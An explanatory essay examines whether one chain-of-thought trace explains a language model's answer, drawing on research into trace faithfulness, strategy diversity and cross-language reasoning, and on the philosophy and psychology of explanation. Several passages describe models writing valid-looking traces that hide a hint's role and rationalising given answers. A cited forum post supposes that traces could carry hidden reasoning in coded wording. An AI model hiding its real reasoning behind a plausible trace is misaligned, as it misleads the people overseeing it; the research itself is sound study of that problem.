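# When Different Reasoning Paths Reach the Same Answer: Can One Trace Explain What a Language Model Did?

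## Traces, answers and the different things an explanation might explain

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace ("trace" for short), and people commonly read them as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. When asked the same question again, the same model may well give the same answer after different steps. Two people who each saw only one of these traces would then explain the answer differently. Whether either explanation is right depends on how traces come about and on what exactly the reader wants explained.

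### How a model writes a trace

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that a trace of N tokens therefore requires N evaluations of the network, one after another.

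Writing steps down can help a language model because each appended token becomes input to everything that follows. One pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace as a way round that limit, since the model can record a partial result and condition its later computation on it. The paper cites a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal about transformers, the standard design for language models. In an idealised setting, a transformer that may write t steps before answering can simulate any t-step computation on a Turing machine, the textbook abstract computer. A trace can therefore contribute to the computation, but the theorem doesn't show that it did so in any given case.

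In a school problem that Fan and colleagues use, a bus driver drives 2 hours a day, five days a week. He averages 12 km/h from Monday to Wednesday and 9 km/h on Thursday and Friday. How far does he drive in a week? One path, meaning one sequence of intermediate steps, totals the hours at each speed first: 6 hours at 12 km/h and 4 hours at 9 km/h, so 6 × 12 + 4 × 9 = 108 km. Another path adds up each day's distance: 24 + 24 + 24 + 18 + 18 = 108 km. Fan and colleagues found the hours-first path in a training set and drew the daily path from correct solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The two paths count as different approaches, or methods, because they pass through different quantities (hours at each speed in one, kilometres per day in the other), even though the multiplication is the same with the brackets moved.

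The two paths diverge at the first number. Suppose the network gives probability 0.6 to "3", which begins 3 × 2 = 6 hours, and 0.4 to "2", which begins 2 × 12 = 24 km. The software then samples the token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Once "3" is in the text, the rest of the hours-first path becomes likely, because the network's input now includes that "3" along with the question. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) represents the possible traces as a tree, with the question at the root and each complete trace as a route to a leaf.

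A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which turns 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so every run should be identical, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). But outputs from the commercial services still vary at zero, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

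Hardware is part of the reason. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points to concurrency on the graphics chips that run the models, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature. In its three runs of GPT-5 on one task of writing software tests, each run succeeded about 96% of the time, but the number of valid tests matched across all three for only 33 of the 43 requirements. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how much token probabilities vary between runs. The variation hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. The probabilities where the two bus paths split, 0.6 and 0.4, are both in that range.

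### Adding up the traces

Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a trace, each one given the question and the tokens before it, and the product is the probability of that trace. For any exact wording it is tiny. A trace of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each would turn up less than once in a billion runs. The answer can be very common all the same, because many traces lead to it:

p(answer | question) = sum over traces r of p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

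The probability of an answer is a sum over every trace the model could write. Each term is the probability that the model writes that trace, multiplied by the probability of the answer given that trace. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this sum. It concentrates on the simple case in which the trace determines the answer, so the probability of the answer given the trace is either 1 or 0.

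Suppose we sample 100 traces for the bus question. Fifty-five take the hours-first path, 35 take the daily path, and 10 go wrong, for instance by averaging the two speeds to 10.5 km/h and multiplying by 10 hours to get 105 km. If every trace on the first two paths ends in 108 and none of the others does, the estimate of p(108 | question) is 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90. With only 100 traces, the true figure could easily be between 0.84 and 0.96. Sampling is still the only practical way to estimate it, because the exact sum runs over too many traces to compute, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*.

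Zhou and colleagues also warn against confusing this pooled probability with the probability that the model gives the answer without writing a trace. The two can differ widely. For example, a model might reach 108 in 90 of 100 runs when it writes steps, but in only 40 of 100 when it has to answer immediately.

By the same counts, 55 of the 90 runs that ended in 108 (61%) took the hours-first path, and the other 39% took the daily path. Someone who sees a single successful trace therefore sees the more common approach about three times in five. The formula deals only with exact strings of tokens, so a human or machine judge has to sort the 90 differently worded traces into the two approaches. How many approaches real models produce is an empirical question.

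### Four questions in one

The question "Why did the model say 108?" can be a request to explain at least four different things. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum.

Someone may want to know why this run gave 108. That is a single event, and an obvious way to explain it is to cite the run's trace. The model sampled "3", the hours-first steps followed, and they ended in 108. Failed runs can be explained in the same way. If a run gives 105, for example, its trace may show that the model averaged the speeds.

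Another person wants to know why the model usually gives 108, as it did in 90 of 100 runs. One trace is weak evidence about that tendency. The hours-first path is missing from 35 of the 90 successful runs, so it cannot fully explain why 108 is so common. A good answer would cite facts that hold across runs, such as what the model learned in training, or that both of its common approaches lead to 108.

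An engineer might be asking what computation inside the network produced the number. In that case, what needs explaining is a long series of numerical operations, and the trace is text that those operations produce and then take as input. It is an open question whether the operations have a single correct description; Fan and colleagues found numbers from both bus paths in the internal states of one network.

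Finally, a pupil may want to know why 108 is correct. Either path fully explains this, and would even if the model had copied the number from somewhere, because the question isn't about the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. This definition covers the run and the computation but not the pupil's question. Much confusion seems to arise because a trace is a derivation, which is the form an answer to the pupil would take. A reader who finds the derivation convincing can easily come to treat it as a report of what the model did.

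### Valid, faithful and complete traces

A trace is valid if its steps correctly derive the answer, whether or not the model relied on them. It is faithful if it correctly represents what led the model to its answer, and complete if it mentions every factor that made a difference to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish validity from faithfulness in much the same way, and propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

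The formula shows how one of these properties can hold without another. Its last factor, p(answer | question, r), contains the question as well as the trace. The network still has the question as input when it writes the answer, so the answer need not depend on the steps in the trace. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw this as two routes, one from the prompt through the trace to the answer and one straight from the prompt to the answer.

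The bus question can be set up so that each property holds without the others. Suppose someone adds a sentence before the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 108. (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses hints of this form.) The model takes 108 directly from the hint but still writes out the hours-first path. Every step is correct, so the trace is valid. It is not faithful, because the steps did not lead to the answer, and it is not complete, because it leaves out the hint. Nobody could tell from the text that the answer came from the hint, because a consistent chain of steps looks the same whether the model worked through it or added it afterwards. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about small models trained on artificial tasks.

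A trace can be faithful without being valid or complete. Suppose the prompt omits the hint and instead opens with a worked example that averages two speeds. The model averages 12 and 9, multiplies 10.5 by 10 hours and answers 105. The trace is faithful because it correctly represents the steps the model used to compute the answer. It is invalid because the driver spends more hours at 12 km/h than at 9, and incomplete because it leaves out the example that led the model to average the speeds.

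A trace can also be complete without having any other merit. Suppose the professor's hint is included again, and the model writes a trace that mentions the hint, says it will play no part, and multiplies 10 hours by 10.5 km/h to get 108 instead of 105. The hint decided the answer, and nothing missing from the trace affected it, so the trace is complete. But it misstates the hint's role, and its arithmetic is wrong.

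Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness. For them, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. By that standard the averaging trace is unfaithful, because it omits the worked example, which affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that turning a network's distributed computation into a line of prose must lose something, and that an omission may show only that the trace is incomplete. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues do not ask a trace to describe every internal computation. The remaining disagreement is over whether leaving out a factor that changed the answer makes a trace unfaithful. If we keep the two terms separate, we can say that the averaging trace is accurate in what it includes but incomplete.

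Barez and colleagues are less settled about validity, which they call soundness. They list it among four conditions that are "jointly necessary" for faithfulness, but also grant that it isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The averaging trace is a reason to prefer the view that validity isn't required.

Jia and colleagues define "complete" differently. They call a trace complete if the mutual information between prompt and answer, given the trace, is close to zero, meaning that once the trace is known, the prompt barely helps predict the answer. The averaging trace meets this condition because once it reaches "10.5 × 10", the answer follows from the text. But it fails the plainer test of mentioning every factor that made a difference, because it leaves out the worked example that led to it. Jia and colleagues also call a trace sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty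 about the answer, and necessary if disturbing it changes the answer. They point out that the three conditions are logically independent.

### Four views

People who agree on all these definitions can still disagree about what a trace explains. One view is that the trace the model produced explains its answer, because the model generated the answer from that particular text. A rival view is that the explanation is the whole distribution of traces the model might have written, and any single run is one draw from it. A more sceptical view is that no written trace explains the answer, because the explanation lies in the network's computation, which is distinct from the text. The last view is that several explanations of why the model answered 108 can be correct at once.

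## How often different paths lead to the same answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used the variety among traces to get more answers right. The Google team put a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write out its steps. They then sampled 40 traces for each question instead of always taking the most likely token, and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This method, which they called self-consistency, in effect estimates p(answer | question) from the counts and returns the answer with the highest estimate. On the bus question, it would return 108, with 90 votes out of 100, but no single trace would account for that result.

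Voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that call for general knowledge. UL2, a much smaller model, only improved from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that trace, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K) because the model gave right and wrong traces similar probabilities.

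Their premise was that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to its one answer, while faulty routes tend to lead to different answers. The accuracy gains fit this premise but don't establish it. The vote would still pick the right answer if a model used the same method in every run, got the right answer 40 times in 100, and spread its errors over a dozen different numbers.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether using different methods helps. They gave three models plans for distinct approaches to each problem and collected solutions written to each plan. They then built sets of equal size that covered more or fewer approaches, while keeping the expected quality of a single solution the same. The sets with more approaches did better under voting and under two other ways of using several solutions. But these models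 were told to vary their method, and a model that simply answers the same question again may not do so.

### What counts as a different path

Lee and colleagues say that two correct solutions follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry;
- the way they set the problem up, such as substituting directly or introducing an auxiliary function;
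- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry.

Wording, notation and layout don't count.

To see whether people could apply this definition, the researchers recruited 17 annotators with degrees in engineering-related fields. The annotators judged 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Two annotators labelled each pair, and they agreed on 64 of the 80. The researchers settled the other 16 themselves.

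They then compared these labels with two common automatic measures. One counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share. The other measures the distance between the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent meaning. Both measures sometimes rated solutions that used the same method as different, and solutions that used different methods as similar. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic and differed only in local algebra, while a third used another method but similar notation. Both measures put the first two further apart than the pair that differed in method.

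Claims about varied reasoning deserve some suspicion when they rest on word overlap or embedding distance. Most solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their method, because they restate the conditions, do the same setup and format the answer in the same way. On the median problem, this overlap was about 61% of the words. Rewording can also change the text without changing the method, as when y = mx + b is written as mx − y + b = 0. After light rewrites of this kind, solutions with the same approach were further apart than unedited solutions with different approaches.

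For larger counts, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. Its judgments matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which the annotators had agreed. By subtraction, it matched the settled label on only 6 of the 16 pairs on which they had disagreed. The counts therefore seem reliable for clear cases, but they depend on the judge for a sizeable share of solutions whose approaches are harder to tell apart.

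It can be unclear whether two solutions use different approaches, as a counting problem in *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The task is to find how many different towers 8 cubes high a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes. One solution is to arrange all nine cubes and remove the last, which gives 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260. Another is to add up the three cases for which colour is left over, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. GPT-5.4 counted all 6,561 three-colour towers and subtracted those that used too many cubes of some colour. Under the coding scheme, this counted as the three-case solution, but it could reasonably be called a new tool and hence a new approach.

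Yang and colleagues also ignore differences in the order of computation. The two bus paths might count as one strategy under that rule. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a figure such as "two approaches per problem" means little unless readers know the counting rule.

### How many approaches a model uses

Lee and colleagues wanted problems that a model could solve in several different ways. They asked GPT-5.2 for four approaches to each candidate problem, had a smaller model try to solve the problem by each one, and discarded the approaches that failed. A judge then checked that the remaining approaches were distinct. The researchers kept the 469 problems that still had at least three approaches.

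Their measure, cov@16, is the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem, averaged over problems. It depends on how many approaches a model uses and how evenly it uses them. In the bus example, correct runs split 61 to 39 between two paths, so 16 correct solutions would almost certainly include both. If we count the paths as separate approaches, cov@16 would be 2.0. With a 95 to 5 split, about 44% of sets of 16 would miss the rarer approach (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44), and cov@16 would fall to 1.56.

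The researchers measured cov@16 on 150 of the problems that every version of their smaller model could solve at least 16 times. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a cov@16 of 2.30, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B had 1.96. Every problem had at least three possible approaches, so both models typically left some unused.

Reinforcement learning here means further training in which a program checks final answers and rewards the correct ones. In GRPO, a standard version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. GRPO raised accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems from 15% to 28% for the smaller model and from 19% to 37% for the larger, but cov@16 fell to 1.79 and 1.76, respectively. A likely reason is that the approach a model already uses most also appears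 most often among its correct answers, so it gets most of the reinforcement.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a similar number of strategies on competition problems in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. They sampled Qwen3-4B-Base until they had 32 correct responses to a problem, and counted 1.86 strategies per problem before reinforcement learning and 1.74 after GRPO. The problems came from recent American mathematics competitions and were not selected for having several solutions. However, the study kept only the 27 of 123 problems that all seven versions of the model could solve 32 times within 256 attempts. The judges counted only the approach that a response finally settled on, so if a trace started with coordinates but switched to similar triangles, the coordinates didn't count.

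| Model | What the researchers counted | Before reinforcement learning | After GRPO | After methods meant to encourage variety or exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (Lee and colleagues) | approaches among 16 correct solutions | 2.30 | 1.79 | 1.52 to 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Lee and colleagues) | approaches among 16 correct solutions | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.51 to 1.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Yeo and colleagues) | strategies among 32 correct responses | 1.86 | 1.74 | 1.85 to 2.42 |

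The last column shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's methods. The 2.42 comes from a training method proposed by Yeo and colleagues. Their method gives extra credit for choices the model was unsure about when the answer is right, and penalises confident choices more heavily when the answer is wrong. The trained model used more strategies than the original model.

Rewarding variety directly worked less well. One method in Lee and colleagues' comparison rewards solutions that share little text with each other. The wording became more varied during training, but about 81% of the increase came from pairs of solutions with the same approach, so the model had mostly learned to word the same methods differently.

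They also rewarded a model for producing approaches that a machine judge considered distinct. A different judge measured its final cov@16 at between 1.43 and 1.50, below the GRPO figure, because the model had learned to produce differences that only the first judge recognised. Even before this training, one judge counted 2.30 approaches and the other 2.03. That gap is about half the drop GRPO caused in the smaller model, so small differences between studies shouldn't carry much weight.

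### What models can do when asked for several methods

A model may be able to solve a problem by methods it doesn't use by default. Yang and colleagues grouped solutions to 80 American competition problems, posted on the mathematics community site Art of Problem Solving, into 217 strategies, or 2.71 per problem. They then asked four models to solve each problem in several distinct ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 184 valid strategies, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 152, GPT-5.4 gave 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 110. All four models solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for only one solution.

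Some of these strategies were not on the human list. Gemini recovered 150 of the 217 human strategies (69%), and Claude recovered 100 (46%). Geometry had the largest gaps. Repeating the same request helped, but on a subset of 20 problems with 55 human strategies, the best model had found only 39 after three runs.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have less strategic variety than people. But the human list pools the work of a whole community, while each model's total comes from one request per problem. The gap disappears if we pool the four models too, because together they found 225 valid strategies, 175 from the human list and 50 that weren't on it. The fairer, less surprising conclusion is that a single model asked once per problem offers fewer methods than a community of enthusiasts has collected.

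For someone reading one trace, counts of the methods a model can produce on request are useful mainly as a contrast with ordinary sampling. We can't infer from them how often the model would have used a second method unasked.

### The same question in seven languages

Two traces can share an approach but differ in their steps. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking six models the same questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model received 500 questions from each of three sets: StrategyQA, MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and SciBench (quantitative science problems). The main analysis kept only pairs of traces in which both answers were correct.

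They compared the traces by step content, step order, and whole-text similarity. To compare content, they split each trace into steps, turned the sentences into embeddings, and matched every step with its closest counterpart in the other trace. They rescaled sentence similarity for each pair of languages so that 0 is the typical level for sentences from unrelated questions and 1 is about the level of a direct translation. The step-order score runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether matching steps come in the same order. For whole-text similarity, the usual method, they turned each complete response into one embedding and compared the two.

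Whole-text similarity averaged 0.77 to 0.86 across the 18 combinations of model and question set, while similarity averaged only 0.50 to 0.63 for step content and 0.31 to 0.47 for step order. The scores depend on the embedding model, so they don't show that about half the steps differed. Rankings are more stable. Among the quarter of pairs most alike as whole texts, 52% to 67% were not in the top quarter for step content. If the two measures were unrelated, that figure would be 75%. Whole-text similarity is therefore only a weak guide to whether two readers see the same steps.

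Rewording could change the embedding scores for single steps even when the method stays the same, a problem Lee and colleagues found in mathematical solutions. Sun and colleagues therefore asked bilingual annotators to rate how equivalent the reasoning was in 60 English–Chinese pairs and 60 English–Spanish pairs, all from Claude Opus 4.6. The ratings correlated moderately with similarity in step content (0.37 and 0.44) and hardly at all with whole-text similarity (−0.07 and 0.03). Annotators cited missing content, coarser or finer steps, and changes of order more than wording when they described the differences. The step measure therefore reflects some of what readers notice, but with a lot of noise.

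The traces often diverged as early as the set-up in the science and multiple-choice questions, and around the middle in StrategyQA. On average, the final step was less similar across traces than the middle steps, even though it states the shared answer.

To check whether changing the language explains the difference in steps, Sun and colleagues ran a control in which they paraphrased questions in English and compared each model's two English traces. They did this for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 337 questions left after filtering. The English traces agreed more closely than traces in different languages on 272 of the 337 questions, and the step-content score was 0.09 higher on average. Language therefore explains some of the difference. But cross-language scores for these two models were mostly between 0.50 and 0.60 in the main study, and adding 0.09 still leaves them far below 1,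 so much of the difference evidently remains when both traces are in English.

The control used a paraphrased prompt, so it doesn't quite match the case of two people asking an identical question. Some of the remaining difference may come from the new wording and some from sampling. Separating the two would require running the same English question repeatedly and comparing the steps, which Sun and colleagues did not do.

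### When the shared answer is wrong

Different errors can also lead to the same answer. On the bus question, a model could get 105 by averaging the speeds, or by misreading the timetable, assuming five hours at each speed, and adding 60 and 45.

Language models do repeat wrong answers. Yeo and colleagues looked at problems that their starting model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. After GRPO training, about 17% of pairs of responses to such a problem gave the same final answer. The figure includes some pairs that agreed on the right answer, and we can't tell from it whether the matching wrong answers came from the same mistake.

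Sun and colleagues compared the steps in 225 English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs of model-generated traces that shared a wrong answer. The traces in these pairs differed more than those in pairs that shared the right answer, but the wrong answers were concentrated on hard questions, where correct traces also differ more. When they compared these pairs with correct pairs of equal difficulty, the gap shrank to a size that chance could explain. The comparison doesn't establish that the errors differed, because a low score for step content could also come from the same error described through different steps.

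The clearest examples of different errors leading to one answer come from traces written to imitate students. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic mistakes for testing tutoring software. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a school problem and a wrong answer, and told it to reason like a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake. They collected 12 traces per answer, removed those that were unrealistic or whose reasoning didn't lead to the intended answer, and kept one for each distinct misconception.

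These traces show that one wrong answer can have several coherent explanations. They can't show how often a model's own errors coincide, because the model was given the answer in advance and wrote towards it, sometimes clumsily. In a problem about plastic spoons, Claude worked out the correct answer, 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to reach the student's answer, 4. Ikram and colleagues designed their filters to reject that kind of trace.

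### How much of the variety is method

When two people each read one correct trace, the most useful number is the chance that the traces use different methods. In the bus example, it is 1 − (0.61² + 0.39²), or about 48%. *FlowBalance* (Huang, Panaganti et al., 2026) estimated this chance on a 2024 American competition, using GPT-5.5 to judge which strategies were the same. It was 10% after training with GRPO, 15% after a second method, and 22% after the paper's own method, which aims to preserve several kinds of successful solution. Each estimate comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the general level of the estimates.

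The counts of approaches are consistent with chances this low. If a model split its correct solutions 90 to 10 between two approaches, cov@16 would be 1.81, close to what Lee and colleagues found after GRPO, and two correct traces would differ in method 18% of the time. But other patterns can give a similar average. If a model had two equally common approaches on four problems in five and only one approach on the rest, cov@16 would also average 1.8, but two correct traces would differ in method 40% of the time.

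One method also dominated in an experiment with an older model, though less heavily. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, used GPT-4o-mini to generate 500 traces for each of several competition problems and had OpenAI's o3 sort them by strategy. The leading strategy was often more than twice as common as all the others together. If it were exactly twice as common and there were only one alternative, two traces would use different strategies 44% of the time. With several alternatives, they would differ somewhat more often. Wu and colleagues do not say that they excluded traces with wrong answers, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

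When the methods differ, they can differ substantially. In one problem from Huang and colleagues, a tetrahedron's six edges come in three equal pairs, with lengths √41, √80 and √89, and the task is to find a number based on the radius of the inscribed sphere. One solution puts the squared lengths into a standard determinant formula for volume. The other uses the fact that 41 = 4² + 5², 80 = 4² + 8² and 89 = 5² + 8², so the tetrahedron fits inside a 4 × 5 × 8 box and its volume is easy to compute from the coordinates of its corners. Both solutions reach 104. The methods are clearly different, but the solutions came from two differently trained models, so they don't show that either model alternated between the methods.

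On mathematics problems, a model's correct traces seem to differ mostly in phrasing, layout and which steps they spell out. They seem to differ in method less often, perhaps in one pair in ten to one in five for the small models trained with reinforcement learning, and possibly closer to one in two for GPT-4o-mini. I put little weight on the exact fractions because they depend on machine judges and on how finely those judges divide methods. Counting how often the written methods match also can't show whether two traces with the same method reflect the same computation.

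These counts of approaches all come from math problems with checkable answers. They don't carry over easily to a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", from the title of the StrategyQA paper. One trace might rely on a comparison of dates and another on the lack of electricity in ancient Greece, and it isn't obvious whether those are two methods or two facts used in the same way. Sun and colleagues measured the steps in traces for such questions, and for multiple-choice and science questions, but didn't sort the traces into approaches. The figures here give no estimate for writing software, planning or open-ended research, where a task may have no single right answer.

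## The view that the trace the model produced explains its answer

Correct traces can differ in method, but each run contains only one trace. Suppose a run on the bus question began with 3 × 2 = 6 hours and ended in 108. The view that the produced trace explains the answer holds that the run gave 108 because of those steps. The daily path would have led to the same number, but the model didn't write it in that run, so it can't have produced the answer. Similarly, if a courier reached Vienna by the road through Linz, that road explains the arrival, even though another road would have worked.

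The view is about single runs, not why the model usually gives 108, so evidence that other runs took other paths doesn't count against it. But it is true only if the written steps helped produce the answer.

### The written steps as causes

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that text in a trace can decide an answer. The researchers asked three open models for 50 short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that almost always appeared (for the scientists, Einstein). The researchers then started the model's trace with a sentence giving a reason to avoid that item. The share of lists that included it fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason. Since the request hadn't changed, the inserted sentence must have made the difference. But the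 researchers had written that sentence, and it was close to an order, so a model's own steps might matter less.

An online forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, gives a reason to think that the words in the trace matter a great deal on hard problems. If a problem needs a longer chain of operations than the network can do in one pass, the intermediate results have to go through the text, because the result of one pass can reach the start of the next only as a written token. The post adds that a row of dots in place of the trace doesn't normally bring the same benefit. A model can be trained to make some use of dots, but since dots carry no information, they don't lengthen the chain. So if a model can't solve a problem without writing, something in the words must carry the intermediate results.

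The best objection is that this "something" need not be the argument a reader finds in the trace. The post's author accepts that a trace could present one reason for an answer while its wording carries a different one in code, and expects this to happen if training discourages revealing the real reasoning strongly enough. The argument also fails on easy problems. If a model can reach 108 in 40 of 100 runs without writing anything, as in the earlier illustration, the bus question doesn't always require a trace. The network may already have the answer after one pass, and may then produce the trace and the stated answer separately from it. Such a trace could be accurate without having caused the answer. Researchers can't tell whether an answer needed its trace by reading the trace, but they can test it.

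### Davidson's problem

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a similar difficulty about human action in a 1963 paper, which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time held that a reason explains an action by showing why it made sense, but does not cause it. Davidson treated a reason as a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, together with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. A driver who raises an arm before a turn wants to signal and believes that raising an arm is a way to do so. Together, the desire and the belief show the purpose of the movement.

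Now suppose the driver has also seen a friend on the pavement and wants to wave. Raising an arm would do that too, so the driver has two reasons for the movement but may have acted on only one. Davidson argued that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without having done it for that reason. Both of the driver's reasons justify the movement, so justification can't distinguish the reason the driver acted on from the one the driver merely had. Davidson concluded that "she raised her arm because she wanted to signal" means that wanting to signal caused her to raise her arm. A philosopher who rejects this conclusion must explain the difference some other way. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again.

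The two bus paths both justify 108, just as signalling and waving both justify raising an arm. But in the run that began with 3 × 2 = 6, only the hours-first steps were in the network's input when it produced the answer, so only they could be the written cause. Someone who holds that the produced trace explains the answer can therefore reject the daily path as an explanation of that run.

The same argument also shows that the trace a model produced explains its answer only if the steps in the trace helped cause that answer. In the earlier example of the professor's hint, the hours-first steps fully justified 108 but did nothing to produce it.

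Even a causal link between the trace and the answer may not be enough. In his 1963 paper, Davidson anticipated a full account of what makes an action intentional, but he later decided that no such analysis was possible without using the notion of intention itself. For traces, the difficult case is the coded message, where the text causes the answer but the argument it states plays no part in producing it. A defender of the view has to say that the answer came about because of what the steps state.

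The comparison with the driver is also imperfect. The driver has both reasons at the time, but a model may not have the daily path in any sense during a run that never mentions it. Fan and colleagues' findings suggest that the network may sometimes compute quantities from both paths, so the absence of the daily path from the text doesn't prove that it was absent from the run.

### Children's addition, one trial at a time

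In a well-known case from psychology, explaining each trial separately gave a better account than explaining the average. Researchers had long believed that first and second graders add small numbers by starting from the larger one and counting up. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists called this the min strategy, after the smaller (minimum) number. If children used it, the time they took should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and average times fit that prediction in study after study.

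In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Robert Siegler describes how his 1987 study overturned this account. He timed young children on simple sums, as others had, but also used their reports of how they had solved each one. The average times again fitted the min strategy, but the children reported five strategies, including counting from one and remembering the answer. Most children used at least three, and they reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

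Siegler then sorted the solution times by the strategy the child had reported on each trial. When children reported the min strategy, the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the data as a whole. For every other reported strategy, it accounted for less than 40%. The reports had correctly identified the trials on which the children were counting up.

The averages could fit the min strategy even though the children used it only about a third of the time. Suppose the min strategy takes 2 seconds plus 1 second per count, and every other strategy takes 4 seconds whatever the numbers. If children use the min strategy 36% of the time, the average time is 3.28 seconds plus 0.36 seconds for each unit of the smaller number. The averages form a straight line, although that line doesn't describe what any child did on any trial.

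Siegler's result supports the principle behind the produced-trace view, that each answer has its own explanation. If a child recalled the answer to one sum and counted up for the next, a single explanation fitted to the average is wrong about both. An analyst could make the same mistake with a model whose correct runs split between two methods.

The result doesn't show that a model's traces are as trustworthy as the children's reports. Siegler had grounds to believe the children because their solution times, measured separately, matched their reports. But when he and Eric Jenkins later followed 4- and 5-year-olds over about 30 sessions as they discovered the min strategy, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

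Timing can't play the same role for a language model. The time a model takes mostly reflects how many tokens it writes, whether or not it uses them. Researchers need another measure, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) offers one possibility. Each of seven open models either solved maths problems step by step or was given the correct answer and told to justify it. The researchers kept only the correct step-by-step solutions, so both kinds of trace ended in the right answer. For five of the seven models, surface features of the text distinguished the two kinds little better than chance. Classifiers that read the network's internal activations did better than chance for all seven, though the signal was weakest in models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces.

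The finding is evidence against trusting a trace just from reading it. It also suggests that something like Siegler's check is possible. But these models rationalised on instruction, and a classifier that detects instructed rationalisation may miss unprompted rationalisation. Sorting traces into two groups also doesn't show which steps, if any, led to a particular answer.

### When people cite the wrong cause

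The best-known evidence against trusting self-reports comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

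In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the psychologists had chosen to prompt a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were expected to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the prompted answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

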